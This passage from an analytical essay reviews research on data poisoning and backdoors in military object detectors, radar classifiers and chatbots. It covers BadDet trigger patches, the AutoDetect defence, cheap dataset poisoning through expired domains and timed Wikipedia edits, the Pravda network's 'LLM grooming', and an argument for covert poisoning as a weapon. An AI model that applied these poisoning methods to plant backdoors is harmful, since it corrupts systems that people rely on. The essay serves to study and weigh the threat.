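| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92 | 5–10% |
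| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86 | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77 | 37–50% |

The best result was 52 per cent, and the F1 score fell from 94 to 72. Any developer with a correctly labelled test set would see a drop that large. A test set held out from the same poisoned data would contain the same false labels and might hide the drop.

The patch may have contributed little even to the successful attacks. In many cases, the models mislabelled clean images as trucks at least as frequently as patched ones. If a model mistakes 40 of 100 tanks for trucks with or without the patch, the attacker gains nothing by using it, and the poisoning is indiscriminate rather than a working backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues leave open how much the patch contributed.

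They still conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to BadDet, but they doubt that the attack is practical and call poisoning of object detectors "underdeveloped". Their results support this doubt better than they support the claim of vulnerability. They also warn that stealthier attacks, which already work on image classifiers with far less poisoned data, would be much more dangerous if someone adapted them to detectors.

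### Would another attack have done better?

Changing every label with one patch is among the hardest of the four BadDet attacks, because the patch can be far from the objects it must affect. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested the version that puts the patch on the object itself, using a blue square on traffic signs. On YOLOv5, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time, and the detector's accuracy score on clean images fell only from 60.9 to 56.3. In photographs of real signs with a real blue square, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

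Other detectors resisted better. They often reported both the false label and the true one for the same sign, so a person looking at the output would have a good chance of noticing. Making signs disappear by poisoning the data alone was also unreliable. The success rate of one such method on real signs ranged from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent, depending on the detector. Dunnett and colleagues got 60 to 85 per cent by also penalising the model during training for recognising a sign with the trigger, which requires control of the training and not just some of the data.

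The small size of MilCivVeh may also matter. Poisoning 20 per cent of it means altering fewer than 300 images, which may be too few for a model to learn the patch. In a larger military dataset, a smaller share might be enough.

Hiding a rare target may also require poisoning a smaller share of the images. When Chan and colleagues targeted sheep instead of people, they poisoned only 1 per cent of the images. The trigger then hid 37 per cent of the sheep carrying it from the poisoned model, compared with under 5 per cent from an unpoisoned one. An attacker trying to hide one uncommon type of vehicle would be in a similar position, so the high shares in the TNO test shouldn't be taken as a minimum for every attack.

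### Finding the patches before training

Liezenga and colleagues also built a detector for poisoned images. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on clean photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but makes larger errors on an unfamiliar pattern such as an adversarial patch.

AutoDetect slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across an image of 320 by 320 and calculates the average error in each position. The image's score is the highest of these averages:

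> score = max over windows of (average error between original and rebuilt pixels)

Taking the maximum keeps a small patch from being averaged away over the whole image. The method then compares the score with the errors on a small set of clean images, and flags the image if the score is unusually high. The researchers suggest a cut-off at the 95th percentile or above. (They describe comparing the score with the errors in all clean windows. Taken literally, that would probably flag most clean images, since each has over 87,000 overlapping windows and about one in 20 would exceed the cut-off.)

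The performance measure was the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on the cut-off.

| Method | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, which locates and removes patches | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, designed to find factory defects | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
| TRACE, which tests a trained detector | 0.924 | not tested | 0.939 |

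The TRACE figures come from its developers' own tests, which makes that comparison less direct. Three other methods for finding factory defects did no better than guessing on COCO. Products on an assembly line look nearly identical, whereas clean photographs of vehicles vary widely.

Half the images in these tests were poisoned, and AutoDetect was 95 per cent accurate on VOC. If only 100 images in a set of 10,000 were poisoned, and AutoDetect caught 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the clean ones, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. These false alarms matter less than they did for the medical knowledge graph, because nobody is waiting for an answer. Staff could check or delete all 590 flagged images.

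Small patches are a more serious problem for AutoDetect. With its standard window, it did little better than guessing on COCO images with patches 10 or 15 pixels wide. The researchers question whether patches this small could affect a model enough to matter, but in their attack tests at a 30 per cent poison rate, the highest success rates came from the 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10 and the 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3. The patch size may have been irrelevant if mislabelling caused those results, but the paper gives no good reason to dismiss small patches.

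AutoDetect also had more trouble with a picture of a banana than with high-contrast patterns. An everyday object photographed as part of the scene would presumably be even harder. The researchers haven't yet tested whether removing the flagged images prevents the attack.

### How the attacker gets in

In Liezenga and colleagues' threat model, an adversary secretly changes some of the training images and their labels before the developer trains on them. Later, the adversary attaches a printed patch to a tank or building that is likely to appear in the system's images.

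The researchers chose a printed patch because they think strict cybersecurity makes it unlikely that an adversary could add digital noise to images inside a military system in use. They consider training more exposed. Developing military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is very slow and sometimes impossible, and outsiders can tamper with these resources without access to the military system.

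Their experiment tests only part of this. They used clean pretrained models and poisoned the fine-tuning images of military vehicles, which are the images armed forces are most likely to collect and label themselves. The last column of the BadDet table is better evidence about poisoned pretrained models. Chan and colleagues trained a model on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuned it on clean VOC images. Backdoors that made the model detect false objects or miss real ones mostly survived the fine-tuning, but those that changed labels mostly didn't. The attacks targeted people, who appear in both datasets. A backdoor that hides tanks may be harder to plant through everyday photographs like COCO's.

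If a pretrained model contains a backdoor, scanning the fine-tuning images with AutoDetect won't reveal it. Tests of the model itself are also weak. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that none of the earlier defences it tested worked well against backdoors that affect a whole scene.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same risk with a hypothetical military example, in which a small magenta square makes a classifier label military jets as airliners. They did not test this on jets, but they cite attacks on image classifiers that succeed nearly 98 per cent of the time with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned.

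Whether human review of the training data works depends on whether 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the images are poisoned. If 30 per cent have a visible patch, someone who checks 20 images at random will almost certainly find one. At 0.1 per cent, they would have to check about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and they would still have to recognise the trigger.

### Poisoning compared with physical evasion

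An army can try to hide its tanks from a detector by physical evasion, such as painting them, covering them or attaching a patch designed to confuse the model. A poisoner also has to put something on the tank, but must first corrupt a dataset or model that the enemy later uses.

A poisoner can choose the trigger, whereas an evasion patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, used an ordinary mug as the trigger, and Dunnett and colleagues describe earlier work in which a particular T-shirt hid its wearer. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) notes that attacks requiring full knowledge of a model may often be infeasible, because the details of deployed models are usually undisclosed. But if the military system started from a public pretrained model, an attacker could probably develop a patch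 using that model, without poisoning anything.

Both attackers have to cope with changes in distance, angle and position. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple backdoor with the trigger always in one place, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time there but only about 4 per cent on average across the whole image. In another test, shrinking a 50-pixel trigger to 10 pixels, as greater distance would, reduced success from 87 per cent to under 10 per cent. They addressed these problems by training with photographs of the mug from many angles, at random sizes and positions. However, they assumed the attacker had full control of training, and they poisoned 30 to 70 per cent of the images.

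Evasion therefore looks easier for most armies. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who already has access to a supplier or labelling team, or who needs a trigger too ordinary to attract attention.

### Radar and satellite images

Many military systems use sensors other than ordinary cameras, such as synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from reflected radio waves and works in all weather. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoning on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank. It simulates ten organisations training a classifier together.

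With one malicious participant, the backdoor succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 93 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent without an attack. The participant poisoned at most half of its own data, so poisoned images probably made up no more than about 5 per cent of the total. Existing defences reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 9 and 41 per cent, and the researchers' own defence reduced it to 3 per cent.

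This attack is much stronger than the one on MilCivVeh, but it targets a classifier, so the attacker only has to change one label. The attacker also has to insert the trigger digitally into the radar image while the system is in use, which Liezenga and colleagues think is unlikely. The same objection applies to *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used nearly invisible pixel changes as triggers on radar images. These studies are good evidence that radar models can learn backdoors, but they don't show how an enemy would activate one in the field.

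Attacks designed to evade radar recognition are also hard to carry out in practice. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) proposes placing reflecting objects near the target, because changing the image's pixels would require breaking into the radar system, which is hard. *SAIPAS* (2025) designs an attack with corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong radar signal, but notes that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar recognition system. A printed patch designed for a camera wouldn't transfer directly to radar, so a system that compares data from both sensors should be harder to fool.

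### What the shortage of military data changes

MilCivVeh contains mostly pictures taken from the ground, with large objects and only three classes. Many military detectors process images taken from aircraft, where a patch on a tank might cover a few pixels. Liezenga and colleagues added their patches digitally, even in the test images, and say that firm conclusions require larger, more representative datasets.

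If armed forces keep their training images classified, outsiders can't easily poison them, but independent researchers can't test the resulting models either. A shortage of images also encourages developers to use public pretrained models, which outsiders may have tampered with.

Small datasets also make poisoning easier for an insider. MSTAR has 299 training images of the T-72, so poisoning 30 per cent of them would mean altering about 90. One person who labels images for a contractor could do that in a day.

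Small public datasets can also make models look more capable than they are. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that a radar classifier relied more on the background than on the vehicle. Such a model could behave differently on new terrain whether or not it was poisoned, so tests of attacks and defences on MSTAR don't reliably predict how either would perform in the field.

Human review during use would catch misclassified objects more easily than missed ones. An operator who checks each detection before acting on it could see that a box labelled "truck" contains a tank. If the detector misses the tank, there is no box to check, and the operator would have to search the original image to find it.

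## The case for and against poisoning as a military threat

Experiments can show whether someone could poison a military detector, but most of the fear is about what a hostile state might achieve by doing so in a war. The fullest recent account of this fear is *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), the Israeli memorandum that lists Tay first among its real-world cases. Israel's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate supported the project that produced it.

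### Getting poison into a system from outside

Like the TNO researchers, Hershkovitz argues that a poisoner may not need to break into a military network, because defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models and use public data. If an adversary corrupts a popular model, the corrupted model may end up in many systems at once.

Lohn (2021) made much the same argument in *Poison in the Well*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Lohn added that the software libraries developers use to fetch data and models often didn't check that a file was genuine, or checked it with a method that had been broken for 15 years.

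Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how cheap such an attack could be, in work that Hershkovitz describes. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each developer has to download the pictures separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01 per cent of a dataset this way, or 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million, would cost about $60. They also noticed that Wikipedia saves copies of itself on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a copy is saved. The edit then stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that this could poison at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles.

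To compromise a weapon with either method, an attacker also needs the false data to affect a military task that few public pictures or articles cover, and to still work after the agency's own training. In the object-detection tests, fine-tuning on clean images mostly removed backdoors that changed labels.

Lohn's precedents all come from ordinary software. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that intruders had changed the code in its firewalls. One change added a password that looked like a programmer's debugging code, and nobody noticed it for two years. In 2016 a student uploaded software packages with names similar to those of popular ones, and people who mistyped the names downloaded them, including from 23 US government accounts and two military ones. These cases are good evidence that attackers go after suppliers, can be patient, and can reach military computers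 through public downloads, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a model. Lohn concedes that it is difficult to know how serious the risk is.

An attacker who gets inside a military system also has simpler options than poisoning. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, given access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. For example, someone who can rewrite a targeting system's code has little reason to poison its data and wait for the next training run. Poisoning therefore appeals most to outsiders, but they also have the least control over which data the military ends up using for training.

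### Triggers that wait for a war

Hershkovitz's most alarming argument is that a backdoor could stay dormant until a crisis. The trigger might be a pattern on the enemy's vehicles, a phrase typed into a command system, or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in combat. Peacetime tests wouldn't include the trigger, so the model would fail only when commanders relied on it most, and the failure would look like an ordinary error. Hershkovitz adds that a government can't deter an attack it doesn't know about.

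Backdoors work this way in experiments, but a military planner would also need the poison to get into the training data, the backdoor to survive later training, the model to still be in use when war comes, and the trigger to work in the field. If each of these had an even chance, a number invented for illustration, the plan would have about a 6 per cent chance of success. The attacker would also struggle to find out beforehand whether the poisoning had worked, since the finished model is secret.

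A state could try many times, though. With 20 independent attempts at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72 per cent. Poisoning therefore looks like a bad way to disable a specific system on a given day, but a more plausible way to cause trouble somewhere in a large military. The attempts might not be independent, however, because most could fail together if the defender replaced all its models shortly before the war.

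In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison rivals' military AI, for example so that their drones misidentify American vehicles. Conti thinks the surest method is to have an engineer on the rival's own AI project do it, but that this is also the hardest and riskiest. Conti warns against promising that poisoning will "ensure misidentification" and prefers to say that it may make misidentification statistically more likely. The rival might also keep using the damaged system and blame the United States if the system killed civilians.

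Conti argues for poisoning as a weapon but promises only a modest effect. Conti suggests combining it with camouflage and decoys, which would make a small increase in the error rate more useful.

### Errors that are hard to check

Hershkovitz considers satellites a special danger because nobody can easily go and look at what they photograph. A poisoned classifier of satellite images might therefore mislead analysts for months. The memorandum cites Conti's article among its sources for this, but Conti doesn't discuss satellites.

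Hershkovitz goes too far in writing that neither human observers nor redundant sensors can check such errors. An army can photograph its own tanks from orbit, at known locations, and see whether the model finds them. It can also compare optical images with radar images or pictures taken from aircraft. These checks work less well for hidden enemy vehicles, because nobody has a list of what the model should have found. If poisoning affected only one foreign type of tank, tests on an army's own tanks might miss it.

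A second problem is that even unpoisoned models tend to get worse as the world changes, which engineers call drift. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned models for supplies or maintenance could fail so gradually that staff blame drift. That would make the cause harder to find, but errors small enough to pass for drift would do about as much harm as drift, which armed forces have to manage anyway. Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, might also weaken the poison, unless that data came from the same corrupted source.

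### When commanders stop trusting a system

Poisoning might do harm even if it fails, because commanders who merely suspect it could slow down, overrule a system or stop using it. Conti expects the same effect on America's rivals, who might go back to slower human decisions.

This is plausible, but it is hard to combine with the argument about dormant triggers, because a backdoor has to stay secret to work on the day of the crisis, while suspicion spreads only if people hear about an attack. An adversary who mainly wanted to cause suspicion could claim to have poisoned the data without doing it. A defender would then need good records of its training data to show that the claim was false. How much harm the suspicion does depends on what the military can use instead of the tool. Losing a tool that sorts thousands of images an hour would do much more harm than losing one whose work staff already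 repeat by hand.

### How much of this has happened

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of anyone poisoning a military AI system. Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and offers four representative cases, none of them military. Two of them, the warfarin experiment and the work on web datasets, are research demonstrations. The other two are Tay, which may not have been poisoning, and a network of Russian propaganda sites.

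Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and companies working on behalf of states. That passage of the memorandum names none of the incidents, and its footnote lists mostly academic papers, including the 2017 study in which Gu and colleagues planted the stop-sign backdoor.

To show how a small trigger can activate "latent poisoning" in a military detector, Hershkovitz also describes researchers who put a sticker on a stop sign. But the work cited, by Eykholt and colleagues, is an evasion attack on a model that nobody had poisoned. The correct citation would have been Gu and colleagues' study.

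Small Wars Journal (2026) argues from an analogy with Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid. According to the article, Sandworm corrupted the systems the grid's operators depended on rather than tampering with the grid in real time, and data poisoning works "identically". But in the 2015 attack, the intruders took control of operators' computers and opened the circuit breakers themselves. The attack is good evidence that Russia will target infrastructure, but it was much closer to an ordinary break-in than to poisoning.

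Armed forces would probably keep a successful attack on their own systems secret, which could explain the lack of known cases. The defence intelligence data scientist who said "We see it all the time" about attacks on machine learning may have known of cases that were never made public. Still, with such secrecy, the public couldn't tell whether there had been many attacks or none.

### RAND's test of fooling military AI

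Some of the best evidence on whether laboratory attacks would work in the field comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett, Lohn and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. Hershkovitz cites it to support the claim that poisoned training data could make detectors miss enemy forces, but the study covers evasion, not poisoning. Training data is relevant to the study only because an attacker who stole it could use it to design a better evasion attack.

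The researchers imagined the US military searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. For the camera test, they put printed patches on a Jeep, drove it through the desert and filmed it from a drone. The attacker knew everything about the detection models. When the researchers added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches disrupted detection at some heights but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers concluded that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

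They also calculated that even if a patch worked on 99 per cent of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This estimate is too reassuring because they treated each of the 30 frames in a second as a separate chance to identify the vehicle. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next.

On simulated radar images, metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56. Reflectors show up as bright spots, so they might draw attention to the vehicle they were meant to hide.

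For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues compared an AI-designed attack with much cruder changes to the recording.

| Change to the recording | How often the model identified the speaker |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Noise designed with AI | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by 10 per cent seriously impaired speaker identification, though a human listener wouldn't notice the change. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI attack was designed to fool transcription rather than speaker identification. But the researchers make a convincing general case that an enemy who wants to hide can often do so more easily and reliably without an attack designed for AI.

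Much of this applies to backdoors too, since a camera also has to make out the trigger. An army that can hide a tank under a roof needs neither a trigger nor an evasion patch. Comparing several kinds of sensor, which the researchers recommend, should help against both backdoors and evasion patches, as long as the models aren't all poisoned.

The study provides much less evidence about poisoning that needs no added trigger. A model that had learned to ignore one type of tank would do so at any distance from which it could otherwise recognise the tank. Retraining would be harder than in the radar test, because the defender would first have to find out which tank the model was missing. The results are also four years old, and the researchers expected attacks on speech systems in particular to improve.

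### The Pravda network

The nearest thing to a real poisoning campaign by a state is the Pravda network, a group of 150 to 180 websites that spread Russian propaganda. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a new language model. Hershkovitz reports that more than 1,900 links to the sites have also appeared across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, with about half of those links in the Russian edition.

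The sites seem to have few readers. One that The Decoder looked at had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network publishes so much for so few people, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that its intended audience was AI, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the same team in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent". Copying articles automatically takes little effort, so the network might also exist to impress whoever funds it.

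In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33.55 per cent of the time, debunked them 48.22 per cent of the time and gave no answer the rest of the time, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result a month later in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. No Pravda sites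 came up in a small informal retest described by UTS (2025), an Australian university.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only a Pravda article. All 34 citations came from the ten questions about very specific claims, and none from the three about well-known falsehoods. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of questions.

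That last step is doubtful because, in the earlier calculation for false medical text, poisoned training data also had most effect where little genuine text contradicted it. Both explanations therefore predict false answers about obscure claims, so the pattern can't distinguish them. The percentages also imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Most of the false answers must therefore have come from another source, which could be training data, other websites or the question itself. Thirteen questions in English are too few to settle the matter.

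The audit undermines Hershkovitz's claim that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". Showing that would require evidence about the training data, or at least tests with web search turned off. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page it has just found, retrieval poisoning is the simpler explanation, and blocking the page would fix the problem. Hershkovitz also writes that chatbots gave no warnings about the network's content. In the audit, about two thirds of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing their claims gave some warning, and the rest presented the claims as one side of conflicting reports.

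A propagandist can also fill a data void on purpose. This matters more for intelligence work than for most people's use of chatbots, because an analyst may well ask about a small town or an obscure laboratory that no reliable newspaper has covered. Planted articles have the least competition on such subjects.

Developers can exclude the Pravda network's own sites, as the makers of TildeOpen appear to have done, but propaganda on other sites is harder to exclude. *SWARM* (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites. Graf and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they studied comments posted on ordinary web pages. Nobody has shown that the Pravda network has changed how a military system behaves.

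### What governments are doing

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, along with the data supply chain and drift. It recommends but does not require recording where data came from, signing it digitally and checking hashes. A hash check would catch pictures swapped after somebody bought an expired domain, but not a false Wikipedia edit that was already in the saved copy.

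The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, as well as tampering by adversaries.

US agencies have funded research on the problem for years. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to study hidden backdoors (Resilience Media, 2026). Lohn welcomed TrojAI's public competition for detecting backdoors but noted in 2021 that it used only the simplest image models. Another programme, GARD, aimed to build a testbed for measuring how well AI withstands deception, according to CSET.

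The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. That is sensible advice for data the Air Force keeps itself, but it helps less with a public model that somebody poisoned before the Air Force downloaded it.

International law may do little to restrain poisoning in peacetime. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that the law of armed conflict would cover a poisoning attack during a war. But a state would probably poison the data years earlier, when that law doesn't yet apply. White hopes general humanitarian principles could fill the gap, but admits they would provide neither detailed rules nor a way to identify the attacker.

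The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was partly about tampering by a vendor. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. US procurement law defines that risk in terms of sabotage and "unwanted function" in a system. In court that March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the military was crossing those limits.

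Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or kill switch, and couldn't change a model already running on the government's systems without the government's approval. The argument was about what the company might do in future, not poisoned training data, but the Pentagon's worry resembles the one about a hospital's AI vendor. Approving each update lets the customer control when a model changes, but doesn't reveal whether the new version contains a backdoor.
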